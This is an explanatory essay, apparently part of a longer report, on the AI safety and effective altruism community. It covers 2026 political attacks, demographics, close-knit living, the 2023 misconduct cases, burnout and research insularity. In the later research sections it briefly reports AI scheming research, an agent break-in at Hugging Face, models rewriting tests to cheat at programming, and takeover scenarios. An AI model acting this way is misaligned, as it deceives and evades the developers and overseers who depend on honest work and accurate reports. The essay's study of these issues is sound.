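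According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the administration reasoned that heeding such fears would let China win the race to develop AI. Forlini adds a financial motive, since AI companies had driven up the stock market and a slowdown might bring it down. The posts were part of a wider campaign, which Gold (2026) describes in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

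Effective altruists also faced attacks from the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) accuses the movement of giving Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth and build an oligarchy. The administration, by contrast, thinks the movement will stop the technology companies.

It is too early to tell whether the September attacks have cost anyone a job or a grant. Burns lost his post five months before them, and applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed at the end of August. The first sign will be where those fellows find placements next year. If federal agencies stop taking them while think tanks and Congress continue to, the attacks will probably have had an effect. The attacks may also deter some talented people from applying, which would be harder to detect.

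### Whether the movement is a convenient target

Forlini argues that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to new laws. The movement is easy to caricature, and few voters resemble its typical member. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 per cent leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32.

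In a Politico poll taken after the campaign began, however, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Sacks could reply that the movement's money had frightened them, but fear of AI has also spread among people with every reason to distrust effective altruists. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before their release.

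Effective altruists played a part in starting Humans First, the group behind the letter, and some of Trump's allies suspected it was "astroturf", a campaign by rich donors posing as a popular movement. Voters are entitled to know who started such a group. But effective altruists could hardly have made Bannon sign the letter, and the suspicion is not evidence that releasing untested models is safe.

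Some effective altruists objected to the label "doomer". In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat involved in the movement since 2017, complains that its loudest minority has come to represent the whole movement. She points to the 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates it has helped to save, and says most people she knows in AI safety work on practical problems such as chips and cybersecurity. Many would rather not use the term "AI safety". She also thinks some campaigners sound more certain of catastrophe than they are in order to make people act, which, if she is right, has made the administration's caricature easier to believe.

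## Friendship, identity and dependence inside the community

Most people who answer the effective altruism movement's own survey are young, most are white, most are men and most are left-wing, though far fewer fit all four parts of this stereotype. Many of those who go into AI safety share offices, homes and friends. This helps them find work and makes an unusual career less lonely, but it can also mean that people who complain or leave risk losing a lot.

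### Who joins

The 2024 EA Survey drew 2,078 responses. Among respondents, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, while just 4.5 per cent leaned right. If gender, race and politics were unrelated, only about 36 per cent of respondents would be left-leaning white men. Nearly 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

The survey's organisers cannot tell how well the sample represents the movement, because nobody has a list of members. They suspect that less committed people are less likely to respond. About 40 per cent fewer people took part than in 2022, so a change between the two years may only reflect who stopped answering. The figures are an even poorer guide to the AI safety workforce, since many respondents work on other causes or mainly donate, and many safety workers are not effective altruists.

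There seems to be no comparable survey of the field as a whole. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes women as scarce in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs, but gives no figure. Women fare about as well as men in MATS admissions but make up less than a third of applicants, so the shortage of women among its fellows mostly reflects who applies. The imbalance is similar in computer science, where women earn about a quarter of North American doctorates. Transformer suggests that the field may also put women off by giving low priority to nearer-term problems such as job losses.

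Age may matter more than gender for what happens to people after they join. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a writer who was in residence at Constellation, the shared workspace in Berkeley, in the summer of 2026 notes that many people enter the field before they know what work suits them or how hard they can push themselves. Some students run a university AI safety group almost full-time while doing the bare minimum to stay enrolled. A student may find both a profession and friends through AI safety, whereas an experienced lawyer who changes career already has them elsewhere.

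### Living and working together

AI safety work is concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings. The Constellation resident says it is easy in the Bay Area to work, eat lunch and live with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

Friendship within the community makes it quicker to find people to trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas hiring someone he knew was "just so much easier". A small organisation in a hurry can save weeks this way. A stranger of equal ability has to do more to get the same job, and cannot know that the employer already had a friend in mind.

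Companionship also helps people who take the danger from AI seriously when those around them do not. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a memoir by the EA Forum user tobyj, describes a London doctoral student in 2021 whose lab colleagues thought the danger was science fiction. He felt lonely "and a bit crazy", and expected AI to kill him. A year later he had left the doctorate and felt much better, though he still expected AI to kill him. This is one story, told from memory, and tobyj wondered at the time whether lockdown had caused more of the student's distress than AI.

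People who spend most of their time together also start to resemble each other. One of the Constellation resident's colleagues was troubled to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people around him, so closely that someone else could tell who had influenced him. The resident was mostly glad of the summer's effects but wanted to stay aware of how far their sense of what was normal had moved.

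### Conflicts of interest and the cost of dissent

Close relationships complicate decisions about money and jobs. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they make it harder to find a well-informed person with no personal stake in a decision.

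Academics have the same difficulty. They marry each other so often that a couple's struggle to find posts at one university has a name, the "two-body problem". But a university can send a grant application to a referee in another country who has never met the applicant. When an AI safety grantmaker steps aside because of a friendship, the colleague who takes over may know the applicant too. An applicant who thinks the decision was unfair also has few other funders to approach.

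These ties also make dissent riskier. A researcher who criticises a colleague may be criticising a housemate, or a close friend of the person who will read their next grant application. After a bad enough quarrel, the researcher could need a new job and a new home at the same time, with fewer friends to ask for help. A foreigner whose visa depends on the job may also have to leave the country. No one knows how often this happens, partly because people who keep quiet to avoid it leave no record.

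### The misconduct allegations of 2023

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Many asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and the recollections of others. The allegations concerned effective altruism generally, though some involved AI researchers.

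One case arose in a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. A woman who co-led the house told the other residents that her male co-leader's ex-girlfriend had accused him of sexual misconduct, and recommended that he step down. Both women said the residents then turned against the one who had raised the matter. She said he had also once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both women's allegations and said his co-leader was using the allegations to keep control of the house, but he eventually resigned.

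The residents had tried to reason about the case with statistics. One wrote in a shared document that 1 to 10 per cent of people had committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a chance of 27 to 96 per cent that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". These numbers fit a household of about 31 people:

1 − 0.99^31 ≈ 27 per cent

1 − 0.90^31 ≈ 96 per cent

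The formula gives the chance that at least one of 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault. The residents needed evidence about this man to decide whether he had done what two women said he had, and the formula provided none.

Another woman told TIME that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and that she was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home. She said he made a sexual remark when she arrived. The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped develop effective altruism's method for comparing problems and by 2023 was a director of Effective Ventures' British charity. He resigned that month.

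Effective Ventures commissioned a law firm to investigate, and its boards published their conclusions in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and had upset several of them. In at least one case he kept trying to make contact after the woman had asked him to stop. The boards banned him from Effective Ventures' events and jobs for two years. Cotton-Barratt called the overall impression "broadly accurate" and apologised, though he said the finding about repeated contact confused him.

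Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was also his friend, had heard about his behaviour before the article appeared. The boards saw no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her, but criticised the lack of a procedure for handing the case to someone else. Wise apologised, and said she wished she had asked the women for permission to involve a colleague. Her team then began assigning more than one person to most cases, particularly those involving someone powerful, and passing cases on more readily when a caseworker knew the people concerned. It also started building a system to link complaints about the same person.

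It is unclear whether effective altruism has more misconduct than other groups. Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to much more serious conduct. She questioned whether the movement was responsible for a problem that exists throughout society. The women replied that people who believe they are saving humanity can use that belief to excuse how they treat others. Hospitals and universities have harassment cases too, but their personnel departments have power over staff. Nobody has that kind of authority over a shared house or a party, even if half the guests work in the same field.

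### Strain and burnout

Far more people report stress than misconduct. For an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, and his team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
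| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Of all respondents, 52 per cent said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. The sample is small and includes people outside AI safety. Respondents also chose to take part, perhaps because the subject mattered to them. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the 45 per cent figure.

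People in other demanding careers report similar strain. In a 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Among American doctors, about 45 per cent had at least one symptom of burnout in 2023. The survey questions differ too much to rank the groups, but the results give no reason to think that AI safety workers are unusually unhappy. Like postdocs, many AI safety workers work on short contracts and compete repeatedly for the next one.

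Bad management is another ordinary cause. Several residents at Constellation were surprised by how often senior people gave unclear instructions or forgot things that were not urgent. The writer suspects that a field preoccupied with emergencies rewards people who respond well to a crisis and undervalues those who reliably answer emails.

Some of the strain seems to come from the subject itself. Rodriguez (2026), who presented the podcast episode, also talked to therapists who treat people working on existential risk. They described an early high, when newcomers feel they have learned something important and can act on it. Later, some clients feel a permanent low-level sense of emergency, then alternate between frantic work and collapse. One survey respondent said that because the need is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

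In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist argues that clients in the field have problems highly specific to it, which go well beyond fear of doom. A therapist sees only people who seek help, so their cases cannot show how common these problems are. Greenberg suggests one way treatment may need to differ. Cognitive behavioural therapy often asks anxious people to weigh the evidence for a fear, and many find that they have exaggerated it. But someone who has studied AI risk for years has already weighed the evidence and still thinks the danger is real.

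Greenberg recommends relying on a few trusted news sources instead of following every development. A friend of his is terrified of flying and checks the weather constantly before each trip. The friend flies often but stays afraid, because he learns only that flying is safe if he has checked the weather first. Greenberg thinks reading every story about AI can keep anxiety going in the same way and rarely reveals a new danger.

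People find it harder to rest when their friends admire overwork. Greenberg thinks people in a community that values doing good can end up competing over who works hardest, though he doubts that anyone wants this. Rodriguez admitted that she works hard partly to be admired. Another resident at Constellation, who already struggled to separate work from private life, burned out quickly in the Bay Area, where colleagues discussed AI at lunch and housemates did so at home.

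### Study, savings and children

Some people plan their lives around when they expect advanced AI to arrive. At a London event on AI governance in June 2023, tobyj asked the roughly 70 guests to mark on a chart when they expected AGI and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest cluster was around AGI in about 20 years with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The next largest was around AGI in about seven years with a 75 per cent chance.

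Expectations like these can make a degree seem pointless. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer's decision to take a gap year from Columbia University in autumn 2022. He was working at the Center for AI Safety when the article appeared, and thought there was a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within 20 years. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate. According to Futurism, citing Forbes, she then became a technical writer at the same centre and had no plans to return.

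Both of them found work in the field, but they are poor guides for other students because people who drop out and find no work are less likely to appear in the news. A reply to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* strongly advises against leaving college for almost anyone who wants a career that does a lot of good, unless they have an excellent alternative.

Others save less for old age. In 2022 an alignment researcher told tobyj that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need one. Several readers of this story on the EA Forum replied that they were still saving. One suggested that people working to prevent catastrophes should think of a pension as "a performance bonus for good work". *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes saving a fraction of what one would otherwise have saved.

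Even people who think an AI catastrophe is likely have a financial reason to save something. A 30-year-old who stops paying £200 a month into a pension would have about £217,000 less at 65, assuming growth of 5 per cent a year. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent still has, by their own estimate, a one-in-four chance of avoiding it and needing the money. They may reasonably expect AI to make everyone rich in that case, but that prediction could also be wrong.

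Decisions about children are harder to reverse. *Mourning a life without AI* is by someone whose newsletter is subtitled "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI". A reader objected that this person had more than a 90 per cent chance of being able to raise children in a fairly normal way and simply did not want to, and that parents have long raised children for a world unlike their own. Rodriguez mentions that some people may hesitate for a different reason, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. They might therefore put off having children out of hope for what their work can achieve. These individual accounts do not show how many people in AI safety make such choices.

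### Leaving and staying

Some people do very well. On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Wiblin and Rodriguez introduce Neel Nanda, who at 26 was leading an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. He had dozens of influential papers, and seven of the 50 junior researchers he had mentored were working at large AI companies. Few careers would have given someone so young that much responsibility. Nanda says his success is "mostly luck", helped by giving himself as many chances as possible to be lucky.

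The resident who burned out in Berkeley had arrived well connected and fairly sure they wanted to make a major life change to work in AI safety. They went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing. Sonia Joseph, one of the women who spoke to TIME, started reading effective altruist blogs at 12 and found a sense of community there that she lacked in suburban Boston. She later went into AI research but moved away from effective altruism, partly because of how it treated women.

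Many technical researchers who leave AI safety could quickly find another well-paid job, but they may find it harder to replace a circle of friends, or the belief that their work might help to save everyone. By comparison, a doctor who resigns from a hospital can usually keep the same friends, and still has a licence that is useful in almost any town. Greenberg's survey covered people still working in AI safety, so it cannot show how many leave or how they feel afterwards.

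The Constellation resident planned a small study for autumn 2026 that would interview AI safety workers and, where possible, their parents, partners, old friends and former colleagues. About twenty interviews would reveal little about public opinion, but relatives and old friends can describe how a person has changed since joining the community. A parent might accept that AI is dangerous and still think their child was wrong to drop out of university.

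## Whether a close community narrows the research

People who found AI safety through the same books, trained on the same programmes, depend on the same donors and publish on the same forums may all choose the same research problems and miss the same errors. Either can happen without the other. A field might neglect a whole subject but do careful work on the rest, or study every subject but base all its work on one false assumption.

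Shared blind spots make extra readers less useful. Imagine that ten people read a flawed paper and each has a 30 per cent chance of spotting the flaw. If they judge it independently, the chance that all ten miss it is small:

0.7^10 ≈ 3 per cent

If all ten learned the same false assumption from the same book, they may all miss the flaw, and so may the next ten.

### How ideas spread through the community

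*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the main academic study of this problem. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say four practices sustain it: online community-building (through forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

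The practices reinforce each other. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading the forums' safety papers in their spare time. A forecast that AGI is close can persuade such a student to change career now, and a prize can steer them towards a particular problem.

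In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes how the research began. In 2022 she and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know who did AI safety work. They started by looking at FTX's Future Fund and also examined 80,000 Hours. They noticed that many people came from a few disciplines (computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and some philosophy) and had read the same books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Most of the people Ahmed has interviewed seemed earnest to her, and not all were effective altruists or longtermists.

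This work shows how people and ideas spread together. It can't show that AI safety is narrower than other fields, because the researchers chose not to study a comparable community in depth, and economists also share textbooks, funders and jargon. Starting from the Future Fund would also tend to turn up people close to effective altruism, since Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist. Ahmed has since done more interviews, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk on her preliminary findings.

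The sociology paper *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) describes a less closed field. It maps who publishes with whom and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.

### What insiders complain about

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made.

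| Complaint | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relies too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Communicates badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helped to create the leading AI companies, probably for the worse | 5 |
| Too willing to defer to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Neglected policy and public opinion | 3 |

These counts are minimums, because the question was open-ended and someone who never mentioned insularity may still have thought the field insular. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, but could not interview anyone from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

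Alex Turner objected to long, abstract arguments that rest on loose analogies and that nobody looks for ways to test. He also worried about "hero worship" of thinkers such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. If a few leaders are wrong, everyone who defers to them is wrong too, and may not know why. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, arguing that no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on at the time, though he thinks the best work is now empirical.

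Gillian Hadfield gave an example of what a field full of computer scientists might miss. Many of them assume that "human values" are a set of norms that everyone can agree on and a machine can learn. Social scientists tend to think that norms come from how people deal with each other and change over time. A sign from 2020 telling people to wear masks may still be on the wall, but people know the rule has lapsed. If Hadfield is right, a machine that had learned a fixed list of values would soon be out of date, even if its designers got the mathematics right.

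The experts interviewed also disagreed about a good deal. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like today's language models, while four expected it to be quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two rejected it. A field that simply repeated its founders' views would not divide like this, although people who disagree about many details can still share a mistaken premise.

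In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog finds people's views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they came more from friends and popular writing than from independent thought. But aog also thinks new worldviews often need an "intellectual scene", in which a few people produce ideas and a larger group develops them. Recruitment may make the correlation worse. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, many recruiters are not experts in AI or AI safety, and they have an incentive to win people over with less concern for whether their arguments are sound.

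### Rediscovered methods and talking apes

Many newcomers to AI safety choose mechanistic interpretability, which traces the workings of a neural network step by step. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, have complained to the publication Transformer and elsewhere that these trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that academics had joined in anyway because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

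Rediscovering a method wastes months but does not make the result wrong. A worse problem would be too many people choosing interpretability because it is fashionable. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Grants alone cannot explain the surge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, puts grants for interpretability at only about $1 million and finds that the field received about 37 times the scientific attention that would be expected from that sum. But AI companies pay their own interpretability teams, and that money would not appear among the grants, so Hendrycks may still be right about Anthropic's influence. Researchers can also change course, as Google DeepMind did in late 2025 when it scaled back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

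Research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has drawn a more serious objection, based on a comparison with earlier research on apes. In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes sign language. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Herbert Terrace, learned many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. But when Terrace's team studied video recordings, they found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made, usually to get food or another reward. The researchers had wanted to find language and had read too much into what they saw.

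In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned that scheming research could go the same way. They thought it relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human motives to machines too readily and lacked a clear theory. If an experimenter tells a model to reach its goal at all costs and the model then lies, the experimenter needs to repeat the test without that instruction, because the model may only have been following it.

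Summerfield and colleagues also linked the problem to the community. They wrote that a "small set of overlapping authors" had produced most of the papers, and that people who sincerely fear AI may tend to over-interpret their findings. They took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. They also worked at an institute whose senior staff include people from the same circles, so the community had not shut out this criticism.

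The comparison with apes has limits, because overestimating or underestimating Nim's grammar was fairly harmless. A false alarm about scheming wastes researchers' time and damages their credibility, but overlooking a real case could be far worse, so they have some reason to publish early warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since shown that AI systems can do serious damage outside a contrived test. Researchers still need controlled experiments to find out why a system behaved as it did.

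### Forums and peer review

Almost anyone can publish on LessWrong. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with a good record count for more. Critics can comment within hours, and the author can correct the post the same day. Users later vote on which of a year's posts have held up. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good alignment research on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough by itself.

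A machine-learning conference sends each paper to several anonymous reviewers, who are not supposed to know who wrote it. They score the paper, the authors reply, and a senior researcher weighs the reviews. Hobbhahn says this takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

A forum is good for catching mistakes that an interested reader can see, such as a gap in an argument or an overlooked simpler explanation for a result. But nobody has to read a dull post, and well-known authors get more attention. Readers who know mainly the forum's own literature are also unlikely to notice that somebody else published the method years ago. A conference reviewer has agreed to read the paper and may come from another branch of machine learning, which makes them more likely to ask about earlier work and missing comparisons.

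Conference review has serious faults of its own. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML has condemned. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS gave about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 per cent of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Reviewers also seldom rerun experiments.

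These faults would justify using both systems, but many safety researchers use only one. Krueger asked those outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. Some said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and some were too busy. Others told him, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Krueger also warned that confident but unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users don't know what they are talking about. Those academics then stay away, so the forum loses the readers most likely to notice what its regulars have missed.

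Neither system does much independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With zero cases out of ten, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is:

1.96² ÷ (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 28 per cent

So the practice is probably uncommon. But a paper cannot cite a replication done after its publication, so this measure would miss most of the checking that does happen. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no matching sample from the rest of machine learning. In the field's favour, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly.

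Review of either kind only helps with work that researchers are free to publish, and staff at AI companies often are not.

### Harms that are already happening

Many critics think the field has chosen the wrong problems. Brown University Data Science Institute (2025) put the complaint sharply: "People who have to imagine dystopias are not living in them." Face recognition systems have led police to arrest innocent people, and a health algorithm used in the United States referred too few Black patients for extra care. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

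Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has replied that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues cease to matter. That is true, but where the next researcher should work also depends on how likely extinction is and how much one more person could reduce the risk. By contrast, a person who fixes the health algorithm can be fairly sure of helping somebody.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how far research on AI safety has separated from research on AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of the safety papers and 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

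Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The classifier had to put each paper in one category, and its definition of ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics even if its author called it safety. The researchers also read only titles and abstracts.

Their evidence about company policies does not depend on a classifier. The leading developers' safety policies list the dangers that must trigger extra safeguards, and most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few include a trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere cover it. Under most of these policies, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black people applying for housing would not trigger extra safeguards. The companies may deal with discrimination through other rules, and it is already illegal in many countries, but their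 choice of triggers shows that they adopted the AI safety community's definition of safety.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. But specialists usually work with others in their field, and ethics researchers did so nearly as often as safety researchers (68 per cent of their collaborations, against 74 per cent), so effective altruism can hardly be the whole explanation.

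Funding is another grievance. In *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed told UCLA DataX that work premised on AGI gets far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI. Philanthropists have begun to respond. In October 2025 ten of them, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million effort to give people a stake in AI's future. That is $100 million a year, close to what Coefficient Giving was then spending on advanced AI work. The gifts that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised could easily make funding for the two sides unequal again.

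The people most affected by AI today are also largely missing from the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how researchers unlike him can know how he feels. Moderators know what training a language model can do to workers, even if they may not know how to fix one. The risk of extinction affects everyone alive, though hardly anyone has had a say in how it is addressed.

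Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would solve part of the problem by defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Research on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as research on rogue AI. They propose this because a field's boundaries influence who gets money, who reviews whose work and whom politicians consult. A wider definition would bring more people into the field, but they would still have to decide how much to spend on each danger.

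### What the community got right, and wrong

A community that seems closed from outside may have been the only place where people could work on an unpopular problem. Effective altruists were discussing an AI takeover at their main conference in 2015, before OpenAI existed and before Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most academics stayed away, but donors paid people to think about it for years, and the community's forums let them respond to each other within days. A more varied group with higher standards of proof might well have waited until after ChatGPT's release to start work on the problem.

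Starting early was only useful if the community was right, and some of its predictions can now be checked. In one of the first, made in 2001, Yudkowsky expected his institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably by about 2010, but the institute never came close to building such an AI.

A later forecast is a fairer test because several people gave probabilities for the same event. In 2021, while arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a 2022 tournament a similar question. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. The last column gives the squared error, (1 − probability)², where lower is better.

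| Forecaster | Chance given | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Tournament's specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Someone who answered "50 per cent" would have scored 0.25, so everyone in the table did badly. Yudkowsky did least badly, and the superforecasters, few of whom had ties to effective altruism, did worst. This is only one question, and a different one might have reversed the order. The result does fit a wider pattern in which people who took advanced AI seriously were surprised by its progress, but less surprised than most others. At the end of 2024, for instance, the AI forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted 2025 quite accurately, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

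The community had mixed success in predicting what kind of AI would arrive. Jamie Bernardi, one of the 17 experts, noted that early thinkers imagined an agent that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas modern systems get most of their power from enormous amounts of training data. Bostrom warned that an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for success, would try to seize control of the reward itself. Turner calls it a mistake to treat this as inherent in the method. Companies have since made heavy use of such training, and some models have learned to cheat at programming tasks by rewriting the tests they were meant to pass. Bostrom was therefore too sure of the theory, but he had identified a real kind of failure.

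None of these results tests the most important prediction, that AI will kill everyone. Someone can correctly predict that machines will soon surpass mathematicians and still be wrong about that. The early warnings deserve more respect than most academics gave them, but a good record of predicting how fast AI progresses is limited evidence about where that progress will lead.

### Stricter standards for research

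Navaie proposes a written code for safety research with eight principles, including independent verification and a full account of uncertainty. The argument is that safety research needs stricter rules than the rest of AI because safety researchers must show that something will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests would be impressive in most fields, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1 per cent.

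Under the code, reviewers or funders would score papers on a three-level scale. Authors could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details by choosing among four levels of disclosure. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scorers' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so people can apply the code fairly consistently. It is still unknown whether papers that score well are more often correct.

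Navaie recognises that a research group that adopted the code alone would publish more slowly than its rivals. Concentrated funding might help to solve this problem. If Coefficient Giving required independent checks and paid for them, much of the non-profit field would have to comply at once. But researchers would then depend even more on one funder's idea of good science, so it would be wiser for several funders and conferences to agree on the rules.

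Roytburg and Miller would rather bring safety and ethics researchers together through joint projects and conferences. Both fields already study how to interpret opaque models and how to keep people in charge of automated decisions. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, points out that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is also a good test of whether anyone can align it. Joint projects will not suit every subject. Safety researchers sometimes complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model, while ethics researchers answer that some problems have no technical fix. But critics from the other field are more likely to question an assumption that a researcher's own colleagues all share.

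### The argument over a broader movement

Others want to involve the public. This would change which dangers get attention more than it would improve the research, since a parent worried about chatbots is unlikely to notice that an experiment lacks a control condition. Supporters think the field needs attention more than anything else. Richard Ngo, another of the 17 experts, said that AI safety had focused too much on raising money and gaining influence inside companies and governments, which made outsiders distrust its motives.

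Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for Humans First, argues that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway and that organised voters will shape them. Researchers cannot outspend the industry, so he wants them to join people who fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns about the risk of extinction, also thinks the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". Talk of extinction alone has not attracted crowds. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men.

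The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement could ruin the field's two main assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Demands that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, may make poor policy. A movement that tries to answer everyone's complaints could also drop existential risk from its agenda.

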